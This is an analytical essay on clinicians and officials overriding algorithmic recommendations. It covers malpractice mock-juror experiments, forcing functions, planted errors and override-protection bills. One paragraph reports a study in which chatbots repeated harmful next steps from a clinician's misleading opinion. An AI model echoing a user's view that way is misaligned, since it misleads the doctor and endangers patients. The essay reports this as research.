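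The commission's evidence shows that some staff recognised the errors but could not stop them, so automation bias does not explain their part in the scheme. Other officers may have trusted the calculation or never looked at it closely, and they would have had less reason to come forward. Robodebt received this much scrutiny because it was unlawful and harmed hundreds of thousands of people. Staff who were ignored in the same way under a lawful scheme would probably never have been questioned by a royal commission.

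## Experiments on who is blamed for overriding a system

Managers ignored Colleen Taylor's objections to Robodebt but did not punish her for them. A doctor who overrides software also risks a lawsuit if the patient is harmed. Courts have decided few such cases, so researchers have asked potential jurors to judge hypothetical ones.

### Why AI advice unsettles the standard of care

An American patient who sues for malpractice must show that the doctor owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of care and injured her as a result. Traditionally the standard is what other doctors normally do, and each side's experts describe it to the jury. Some states now define it as what a reasonable doctor would do.

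AI makes both tests harder to apply. Sánchez points out that using it is not yet customary and failing to use it is not yet negligent, so a doctor might be liable for following wrong advice or disregarding right advice. The standard may also change as more doctors use AI. The law professor David Simon told Medical Economics (2025) that this would happen gradually, in some specialties before others.

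In 2019 the legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen argued that the law would discourage doctors from following unusual advice from AI, because a doctor who gives standard care is better protected. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes the resulting guidance that the "safest" use of medical AI is to confirm what a doctor already planned to do.

### Accepting or rejecting a dose

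*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this prediction on about 2,000 American adults. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI tool to recommend chemotherapy doses. The tool recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or an unusual one of 4,500 mg. The doctor either followed the recommendation or gave the other dose, and the treatment harmed the patient. Each participant read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

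| Dose the doctor gave | The AI had recommended it | The AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.77 | 4.55 |
| Unusual | 5.09 | 3.87 |

Participants rated the doctor 1.22 points higher when the AI had recommended the dose she gave, whichever dose it was, and 0.68 points higher when she gave the standard dose. Price and colleagues were therefore right that standard care protects a doctor, but following the AI's advice protected her more. Participants rated a doctor who accepted advice to give five times the usual dose slightly higher than one who rejected that advice and gave the usual dose.

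Since every patient came to harm, the AI's advice was wrong whenever the doctor followed it and right whenever she rejected it. Participants may have criticised her for rejecting good advice rather than for disagreeing with a computer.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts appoint medical experts, whose opinion often decides the case.

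The American pattern recurred, but the AI's support raised ratings by only 0.42 points, about a third of the earlier effect. The effect may have been smaller because attitudes to AI had changed or because the question was worded slightly differently. The German doctors were more lenient than either group of laypeople, and they rated accepting the unusual dose as highly as accepting the standard one.

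In all four samples, participants gave the lowest rating to the doctor who rejected a recommendation for standard care. Melissa Beebe would have been in a similar position if she had refused to draw blood, because both the alert and the hospital's protocol called for it. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, Tacconelli's participants rated accepting and rejecting it about equally. Doctors therefore have less reason to fear rejecting advice that departs from normal practice.

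### Missing what the software found

In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues asked more than 1,300 adults for a verdict, rather than a rating, in lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in a stroke patient's brain or a lung cancer. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for the brain bleed.

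| What participants learned about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often it wrongly clears a scan | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 73% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in each version, but many more participants blamed her when she had contradicted a correct AI (79% in the lung cancer case). Telling participants the AI's error rate made them more sympathetic to the radiologist, whether she had contradicted the AI or agreed with it. A hospital that measures how often its software is wrong could therefore give its doctors a better defence.

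In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, published by Axios on 23 November 2026, Bettelheim (2026) reported that doctors who disagree with AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. The article's figures for the two cases come from the same *NEJM AI* paper, so it does not provide evidence from a second experiment.

Participants may have blamed the radiologist because the AI's correct flag showed that the bleed was visible, rather than because she overrode the AI. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin's observation that once someone points out an abnormality to jurors, they find it hard to excuse a trained radiologist for missing it. A colleague's correct reading might have damaged her defence just as much. To test this, researchers would need a version of the experiment in which another radiologist, rather than an AI, had found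 the bleed.

The experiment also didn't measure how many people would blame a radiologist for accepting a false bleed flag and withholding a useful drug from a stroke patient. A radiologist deciding whether to override a flag needs to compare that figure with the 73% who blamed the radiologist for overriding a correct one. The 50% figure can't be used instead, because it comes from a case in which the AI flagged nothing.

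Bernstein's team then tested whether the radiologist's way of working affects blame. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes the experiment, which had 282 participants. Penn State announced the paper's publication in *Nature Health* in March 2026. The radiologist again missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. When she read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 75% of participants sided with the patient. When she read it first without the AI and then again with it, 53% did, close to the figure for a radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment. Participants apparently gave her credit for forming her own view, even though she stuck to a wrong one.

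### A shield for following or a penalty for overriding?

Older experiments used simpler decision aids. In one, reported in *Physician evaluation following medical errors* (Pezzo, 2006), 166 medical students and 154 undergraduates judged a doctor whose patient had a bad outcome. The doctor had agreed with a computer aid, followed it against his own opinion, defied it or not used one. Participants blamed him less if he had agreed with the aid or followed it against his own opinion. They blamed him about as much when he had defied it as when he had no aid.

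Pezzo's participants therefore excused doctors who followed the aid, but did not add blame for those who defied it. Bernstein's participants, by contrast, blamed the radiologist more for contradicting the AI, but gave her little or no credit for agreeing with it. The gap between 56% and 50% could easily be due to chance. In both studies, a doctor who made a mistake was blamed less after following the advice than after rejecting it.

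The medical students judged less harshly than the undergraduates but accurately predicted the undergraduates' responses. This is modest evidence that future doctors do not overestimate how harshly laypeople will judge them.

In a more realistic experiment, defying an aid had a weaker effect. For *The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid* (2008), Arkes, Shaffer and Medow sent American adults a DVD of a mock trial about suspected appendicitis. Jurors sided with the doctor more often if his decision whether to operate fitted the patient's symptoms. Whether he had used a decision aid made no difference to the verdict. But among jurors who found him liable, those who had seen him defy the aid wanted a harsher punishment than those who had seen him follow it.

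*Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2006), an earlier conference summary, also reported an effect on verdicts. According to the summary, the 655 people who returned usable answers were more likely to find against a doctor who ignored an aid's high score for appendicitis. The later journal article deserves more weight, and the difference between the two reports suggests that the effect was not robust.

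The type of aid may explain part of the difference from Bernstein's results. The aid in the mock trial was a simple score based on the patient's symptoms, which jurors had heard about anyway. In the brain bleed case, jurors had no other way to judge the scan, so they learned more from the AI's flag.

A doctor might also try to avoid blame for overriding the software by not looking at its advice. In Pezzo, Nash and colleagues' *Effect of Having, but Not Consulting, a Computerized Diagnostic Aid*, participants did not rate a doctor as less competent when he had failed to consult an available aid. They were not deciding a lawsuit, where a lawyer could argue that ignoring an available tool was careless. But if jurors agreed with these participants, a doctor would take less legal risk by not consulting the software than by reading its advice and overriding it.

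### The four combinations

A practitioner can follow or override a system, and the system can be right or wrong. Almost all the evidence about blame comes from cases where her choice turned out badly.

| | Blame in experiments | Blame in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Followed, system wrong | 50% sided with the patient over the brain bleed; doses rated 5.1–5.8 out of 7 for reasonableness | Patients have sued doctors for relying on wrong output |
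| Overrode, system right | 73–79% sided with the patient when AI had found the bleed or cancer; doses rated 3.9–4.6 | Risk of a lawsuit or discipline, but little case law |
| Followed, system right | Not tested in these experiments | Usually no injury to sue over |
| Overrode, system wrong | Not tested in these experiments | Usually no injury to sue over, but an employer may still object |

*The dose ratings come from Tobia and colleagues and the verdicts from Bernstein's experiment.*

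A doctor who turns out to be wrong therefore faces less risk after following the system than after overriding it, but half of the mock jurors still found against a radiologist who had agreed with a mistaken AI.

Doctors also risk being sued for following a system. In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023), doctors accepted the output of heart-screening software that classified a young adult as "normal" despite a family history of congenital heart defects. The patient died weeks later. Mello and Guha (2024) report in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* that the court allowed a trial on the claim that the doctors should have scrutinised the software's result or reached the right answer independently. The ruling did not establish that the doctors were negligent.

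The court dismissed an ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the developer's licence left the final decision to the doctors. A law firm's overview, *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, suggests that marketing and training materials should describe AI as an aid to independent medical judgement, not a replacement, to reduce the risk of litigation. A developer can therefore argue in its defence that the doctor was formally free to override the system, even if her hospital makes overriding difficult. AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) describes American law as generally leaving negligence liability with doctors.

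Courts have decided very little about blame for following or overriding a system. Mello and Guha reviewed 803 cases and found 51 relevant decisions on physical injuries involving AI or other software, some of them outside healthcare. In the medical cases they describe, patients sued doctors for relying on software that was wrong, rather than for overriding software that was right. This does not show that overriding is safer, because many patients would never learn that a doctor had dismissed a correct recommendation.

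Sánchez cites a September 2026 article by Daniel Sokol reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. The doctors' regulator has also received referrals about misuse of AI. It is too early to tell whether following AI recommendations or overriding them will cause more trouble.

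A nurse who correctly overrides a bad alert is unlikely to be sued for it, but she may still have to answer to her manager, as naviHealth's staff did. The participants in these experiments were mock jurors, students and German doctors rather than managers, so the results don't show whom a manager with a target to meet would blame.

### From questionnaires to trials

Participants in Tobia's experiment read a short story online, whereas jurors in a real trial hear experts from both sides and discuss the case with each other. A third of the participants who finished failed comprehension checks. Tobia and colleagues excluded them, though including them did not change the overall result.

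Deliberation could make the difference between verdicts larger or smaller. Suppose twelve jurors always adopt the view of their initial majority and find for the doctor if evenly split. The patient then wins about 39% of trials if each juror has a 50% chance of siding with her, and about 92% if the chance is 73%. But a good defence expert might remove much of the gap before deliberation by persuading jurors that the AI often raises false alarms.

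AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* notes that most radiology malpractice suits do not go to trial. Mock verdicts still matter because lawyers negotiating a settlement consider what a jury might do. But each side's evidence, the severity of the injury and the cost of a trial also affect the settlement.

The experiments also begin after the patient has come to harm, whereas a doctor must decide beforehand. If she is 80% sure that a recommendation is wrong, following it is much more likely to cause harm than overriding it. Suppose every mistake led to a trial, and she had a 50% chance of losing after following wrong advice and a 73% chance after overriding right advice. Her chance of losing would then be 40% if she followed the recommendation and about 15% if she overrode it. Under these assumptions, overriding would be legally safer whenever she was more than 59%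 sure that the advice was wrong.

She would need to be much surer before rejecting advice to order another scan. If her chance of losing a case over an unnecessary scan were only 5%, the threshold would rise to 94%. Bernstein told Axios that one concern was an increase in "defensive medicine", in which doctors order extra tests to protect themselves. Some professionals seem to respond to legal risk in this way. In Gomaa, Hunton and Rose's experiment, *The effects of control risk and litigation risk on decision aid reliance* (2008), 118 auditors relied more on a decision aid when the risk of litigation was high.

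In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield doctors from liability when AI products harm patients. Such a law could keep a doctor who reasonably followed bad advice from being blamed for a developer's mistake. But unless it also protected doctors who reasonably overrode the advice, it would make following the advice even safer compared with overriding it.

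## Trials of ways to protect independent judgement

Remedies for automation bias have to make practitioners examine the case and think for themselves, while remedies for pressure have to make it easier and safer to act on their conclusions. A law that protects reasonable overrides, for example, helps a doctor who already disagrees with the software, but not one who never examined the patient and so has no disagreement to act on. Researchers can use a website and a few hundred volunteers to test ways of making people think, but testing a change in paperwork or discipline requires an employer willing to alter its rules. The case for such changes therefore rests mostly on reasoning about incentives and on what went wrong in particular offices.

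### Deciding before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick, habitual decision and makes the person think it through. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and a rule that doctors must consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

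*To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, tested three forcing functions on American adults recruited online, and its analysis included 199 of them. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons, but in a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the right ingredient. Some participants saw its advice at once. Under the forcing functions, others had to answer before seeing the advice, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. A further group had no AI.

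| Share who picked the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong (3 meals in 12) | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| When the AI was right (9 meals in 12), estimated | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing functions undid nearly half of the harm from wrong advice. Participants followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient 48% of the time with a forcing function and 64% without one. But they were no more accurate overall. This may be because they also rejected some good advice, as the middle row (calculated from the other two) suggests. The five-point loss from doing so could be due to chance, but it applied to three times as many meals as the gain from rejecting wrong advice.

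If people behaved the same way with other systems, a forcing function would raise accuracy only where the system was wrong in more than about one case in five. With a system that was wrong in one case in twenty, accuracy would fall by nearly four percentage points. The forcing function could still be worthwhile there if following a wrong recommendation did more than five times as much harm as rejecting a right one. With sepsis alerts, however, rejecting a right alert usually does more harm than following a wrong one.

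The three forcing functions did not differ significantly, so the experiment is not evidence that answering first works better than a short delay. A delay is simple to add, but an official with 40 recommendations a day would lose 20 minutes to it. If her caseload stayed the same, she might make up the time by checking less.

The results give only limited support to the common objection that people dislike being slowed down. Participants found the forcing functions more complex, rating them 2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64 when the advice appeared at once. But they did not find the task harder, and their trust in the AI and willingness to use it were not significantly lower. The people who liked and trusted the AI most tended to do worst when it was wrong, which complicates a hospital's choice of software. The forcing functions also helped people who enjoy mental effort more than people who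 don't.

Evidence from clinicians is less direct. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues (2026) in which doctors received the AI's opinion either before or after forming their own. Both orders improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, so doctors who judge first can still benefit from AI. The dermatologists in Küper's study also answered first and then ignored most of the good advice, but no group saw the advice first, so the order may not have been the reason.

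Other trials require practitioners to make an independent decision first, but don't test the effect of this requirement. In *Bridging the experience gap*, Yang, Zhang and Wang (2026) randomly assigned 32 junior anaesthetists to work with or without a language model, and only those with the model had to make an independent decision first. Any difference between the groups would therefore reflect the combined effect of the model and the requirement.

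A doctor who has already formed a view may type it into a chatbot's prompt, which could influence the answer. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested this effect with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on 61 cases. The models received either an expert's opinion or a deliberately misleading one, and the researchers counted how often the models repeated harmful next steps from the misleading opinion. If a model repeats the doctor's view, its agreement is not a second opinion, so she should record her view separately and keep it out of the prompt until the model has answered.

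Recording a first opinion can also protect a practitioner from blame. In the mock-juror experiment by Bernstein's team, jurors blamed the radiologist less when the radiologist had read the scan before consulting the software. But a manager could also use the record to find every case in which a practitioner disagreed with the software. An employer that penalises disagreement could then put more pressure on her, and she might start recording the answer she expects the software to give.

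### Making errors easier to find

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argued that people decide whether to check an AI's advice by weighing the effort against what they gain from it. In five studies, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance, or following the AI when it was wrong, when the maze was hard to solve unaided and the explanation made the answer much easier to check. Explanations that were as hard to follow as the maze itself did not help. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

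Explanations may fail so often in medicine because clinicians can't easily use them to check the AI's answer. Anyone can see whether a path drawn through a maze runs into a wall, but a radiologist shown a highlighted patch on an X-ray must still decide whether it is a tumour. In a trial by Jabbour and colleagues, visual explanations did not remove the harm from a biased AI.

A more useful display would give practitioners the information they need to check a recommendation. For example, a sepsis alert could list the readings that triggered it and show whether the model used the patient's leukaemia diagnosis, which a nurse could check in seconds. A family's risk score is harder to improve this way, because the caseworker may still have to phone the school to confirm the details behind it.

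Displays of uncertainty are meant to show people which cases to check. In the meal experiment, some participants who saw the advice immediately also saw the AI's confidence whenever it was low. They did not do significantly better than those who saw only the explanation.

How well such warnings work depends on whether the software marks the cases it is likely to get wrong. Suppose a system is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and marks 200 as uncertain. If 80 of the errors are among those 200, a caseworker who checks only the marked cases will examine most of the errors. If the marks are no better than random, she will examine about 20. Even good marks can lead her to stop checking the other 800 cases, which still contain 20 errors.

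An organisation could go further and withhold recommendations where the system is known to be weak. A hospital that found its sepsis model unreliable for leukaemia patients could switch it off for them, and Melissa Beebe would not have had an alert to obey. But nurses who are used to the software may take the lack of an alert as a sign that the patient is fine, as Skitka's students seem to have done. The screen should show a message that the system has not assessed this patient, and the hospital should check that nurses notice it.

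### Training, warnings and planted errors

Training reduced only one kind of error among Skitka's students, and Qazi's doctors adopted a chatbot's mistakes even after a course on AI. Training is cheap, though, and the duty in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act to keep overseers aware of automation bias may encourage more of it. A course may work better if it lets people practise on the errors their own software makes. But seeing errors can also make people too distrustful, as happened with Dzindolet's students, so the course should measure how much good advice people reject afterwards.

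One way to keep people checking after the course is to plant errors in their work. Airport security software does something similar by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags. Good systems give people little reason to check and little practice at it, and planted errors address this weakness. If a system is wrong once in a hundred cases, an official who handles 40 cases a day sees about two errors every five days. Planting one error a day would raise that to seven, and the employer would know whether she caught the planted ones.

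A planted error in a hospital must never reach a patient, so the software would have to reveal it as soon as the doctor accepted it. The doctor might also start to suspect correct advice, especially in an emergency, when she has no time to check whether it is a test. The method seems safer for work such as reviewing benefit claims, where the software can hold a decision for a few minutes before sending it. If managers punish staff for missing planted errors but not for rejecting correct advice, they will teach them to reject too many recommendations.

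### Reasons for accepting as well as rejecting

None of these measures would help an official who has spotted an error but finds it easier to agree. The UK Home Office asks officials for an explanation only when they reject a recommendation from its immigration software. If they also had to explain acceptances, agreeing would no longer save them effort. The earlier threshold model can be used to estimate the effect.

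In that model, q is the practitioner's probability that the recommendation is wrong, F and V are her costs of wrongly following and wrongly overriding, and k is the effort of overriding. Let c be the effort of explaining an acceptance. Following now costs her qF + c, while overriding still costs k + (1 − q)V, so she overrides when

q > (V + k − c)/(F + V).

If both explanations take the same effort, c equals k and the paperwork cancels out. The next table applies this to the situations in the earlier example.

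| Situation | F | V | k | Threshold if only overrides need a reason | Threshold if both need one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal blame | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 60% | 50% |
| A mistaken override costs three times as much | 1 | 3 | 0.2 | 80% | 75% |
| Following brings cover, which halves its cost | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 67% |
| Very heavy paperwork | 1 | 3 | 1.2 | she never overrides | 75% |

Equal paperwork makes the most difference where the paperwork was heaviest. It lets the practitioner in the last row reject a recommendation she is certain is wrong, which she would otherwise have followed. It does little for the practitioner in the second row, because she mainly worries about being blamed for a mistaken override.

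Asking for no reasons would produce the same thresholds as asking a practitioner for reasons both when she follows a recommendation and when she overrides it. The argument for asking in both cases is that she may have to open the file to write the explanation. Asking in both cases is also closer to what worked in the 2000 experiment, in which students who had to justify their accuracy checked the aid more.

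But some officials would paste in a stock phrase. If pasting takes a quarter of the effort of explaining an override, the threshold in the second row falls only from 80% to 79%. If an honest explanation takes five minutes, an official with 40 recommendations a day would spend three hours and 20 minutes explaining all her decisions.

Random sampling would take less time. The software could pick one in five of an official's decisions, whether she accepted or rejected the recommendation, and ask for a reason only after she has decided. She would write about eight explanations a day, which takes 40 minutes, and agreeing with the recommendation would not make her less likely to be asked for one.

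The Illinois General Assembly's bill *HB4804* would require a registered nurse to "document the rationale for accepting or rejecting any output" from AI. Her employer could not retaliate against a "good faith refusal" to use AI when patient safety required refusing. Because breaking the bill's AI rules would be a ground for discipline, the nurse could be disciplined for accepting advice without a proper review, even if her hospital gave her no time for one. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for HB 4804* (2026), the House sent the bill back to its Rules Committee on 27 March 2026, after a hearing planned for that day was cancelled.

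### Keeping score without setting targets

An employer that stops asking for one-sided explanations can still put pressure on staff with targets like naviHealth's or monthly meetings about overrides like Allegheny County's. It would lose little by removing such targets, because managers could still check the software's accuracy by comparing forecasts with outcomes across the organisation.

They could also record whether overrides turned out to be right, because overrides can make decisions worse, as overrides by most of the bail judges did in the study by Angelova and colleagues. But a tally for each person would take a long time to become informative. If a nurse is right in 30 of 50 overrides, her true success rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 74%, so her manager could not tell whether she was doing better than a coin toss. With 400 overrides and the same success rate, the range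 narrows to about 55–65%, but few nurses will override that often in a year.

Hospitals would get useful answers sooner if they grouped overrides by reason. If 40 nurses each reject ten alerts because the patient has leukaemia, and 360 of those 400 alerts prove false, the hospital has good evidence that its model handles leukaemia badly. Nobody needs to know which nurse rejected which alert. The hospital would also have to follow up a sample of accepted alerts to find the errors that nurses let through.

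Staff need time to use any of these protections. A caseworker who has ten minutes for each family cannot investigate a score that takes an hour to check, even if she is free to reject it. An employer could set aside review time for cases where the first opinion differs from the software's recommendation. If that happened in 12 of 40 cases a day, even 15 minutes for each of the 12 would take three hours, so the employer would have to reduce caseloads or accept that nobody will check most disagreements properly.

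### Laws that protect overrides

Employers may not give up these forms of pressure voluntarily, so some American politicians want to ban them. State legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI and health care in the first half of 2026, and 29 became law, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026). A proposal in the US Senate dealt directly with overrides.

Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Right to Override Act* in October 2025. MeriTalk reports that Markey had heard from nurses who could not override software without permission, the same problem Beebe described at UC Davis. The bill would require health care employers to let a professional override an output "in a timely manner" if she judges this "appropriate for the patient". Employers could not take "an adverse employment action" against her for doing so, a term that covers dismissal,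 poor performance reviews, worse schedules and lost promotions. Fines could reach $76,987 for a violation and ten times as much for repeat violations, and workers could sue.

The bill would also cover nurses and others who make coverage decisions for insurers. naviHealth fired Amber Lynch, a case manager, partly for missing its length-of-stay target. Under such a law, a case manager like her could have argued that the company was punishing her for departing from its forecasts.

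The bill would require employers to prohibit sharing data on how often an identifiable professional follows or rejects the software, except to inform patients or in legal proceedings. This would make monthly rankings of staff by how often they override the software unlawful. It might also stop a supervisor from learning that one doctor keeps rejecting correct cancer warnings, although the employer could still study the software's performance. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to Modern Action, a website that tracks legislation.

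California's AB 2575 got further. Assemblymember Liz Ortega, who wrote the bill, said in Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575* that health workers may be blamed if they follow a wrong output and punished if they override it. The final text, published by CalMatters (2026), would have barred employers from retaliating against workers "based solely on" their "override of, or reliance on, the output" of clinical AI. Workers would still have had to meet the standard of care and follow their employer's written policies, except any policy requiring them to "accept, defer to, or refrain from overriding the output."

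Under that exception, a hospital could not have justified disciplining Beebe with a rule that nurses must obey the alert. It might still have relied on a general rule that nurses must test anyone with signs of sepsis, whether or not software had flagged the patient. The word "solely" would also have helped employers, who could have pointed to another reason for the punishment.

The California Hospital Association objected that AB 2575 would shield a clinician whose override harmed a patient. In the threshold model, if a law removed every personal cost of a mistaken override but left the cost of following a wrong recommendation (F = 1, V = 0, k = 0.2), a nurse who thought only of herself would override whenever she was more than 20% sure that the system was wrong. If she also cared about the patient, and either mistake added 10 to her costs, the threshold would be about 49%. AB 2575 would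 have created less of an imbalance than that hypothetical law, because it protected reliance as well as overrides and left malpractice law and professional licensing in place. The federal bill's ban on adverse employment actions protects only overrides.

Another part of AB 2575 would have barred developers and hospitals, if a patient sued them over harmful software, from arguing that a nurse's failure to override it broke the chain of responsibility. They could still have presented evidence that the nurse shared the blame. The rule would have made it harder to use the nurse as what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

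Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), Newsom objected that the state's Labor Commissioner would have to decide questions about clinical standards without the expertise to do so. To avoid this, the bill stated that the Commissioner need not determine whether a worker had met the standard of care. But if a hospital claimed it had disciplined a nurse for dangerous care, the Commissioner would have had to judge whether that was the real reason, which is hard to do without forming some opinion of the care.

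The protections in the Illinois, federal and vetoed California bills are not in force, so nobody has been able to measure whether they lead nurses to override algorithmic recommendations more often, or more wisely. Illinois does already forbid employers to punish a nurse who refuses to delegate a task because of concerns about patient safety. Researchers could gather some evidence from this related rule by asking nurses there whether they know about it and have ever used it.

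On the day of the veto, Newsom signed a milder bill, AB 1979. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* (2026) describes it as requiring providers to take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed professional "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgement" when software informs care. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) lists the bill's sponsor as the California Nurses Association, which also sponsored AB 2575. The hospital association opposed AB 2575 but took a neutral position on AB 1979, which lacks the vetoed bill's ban on retaliation. A nurse disciplined for overriding the software could argue that her hospital had failed to take reasonable steps, but she would have to persuade a regulator or a court that the duty covers such discipline.
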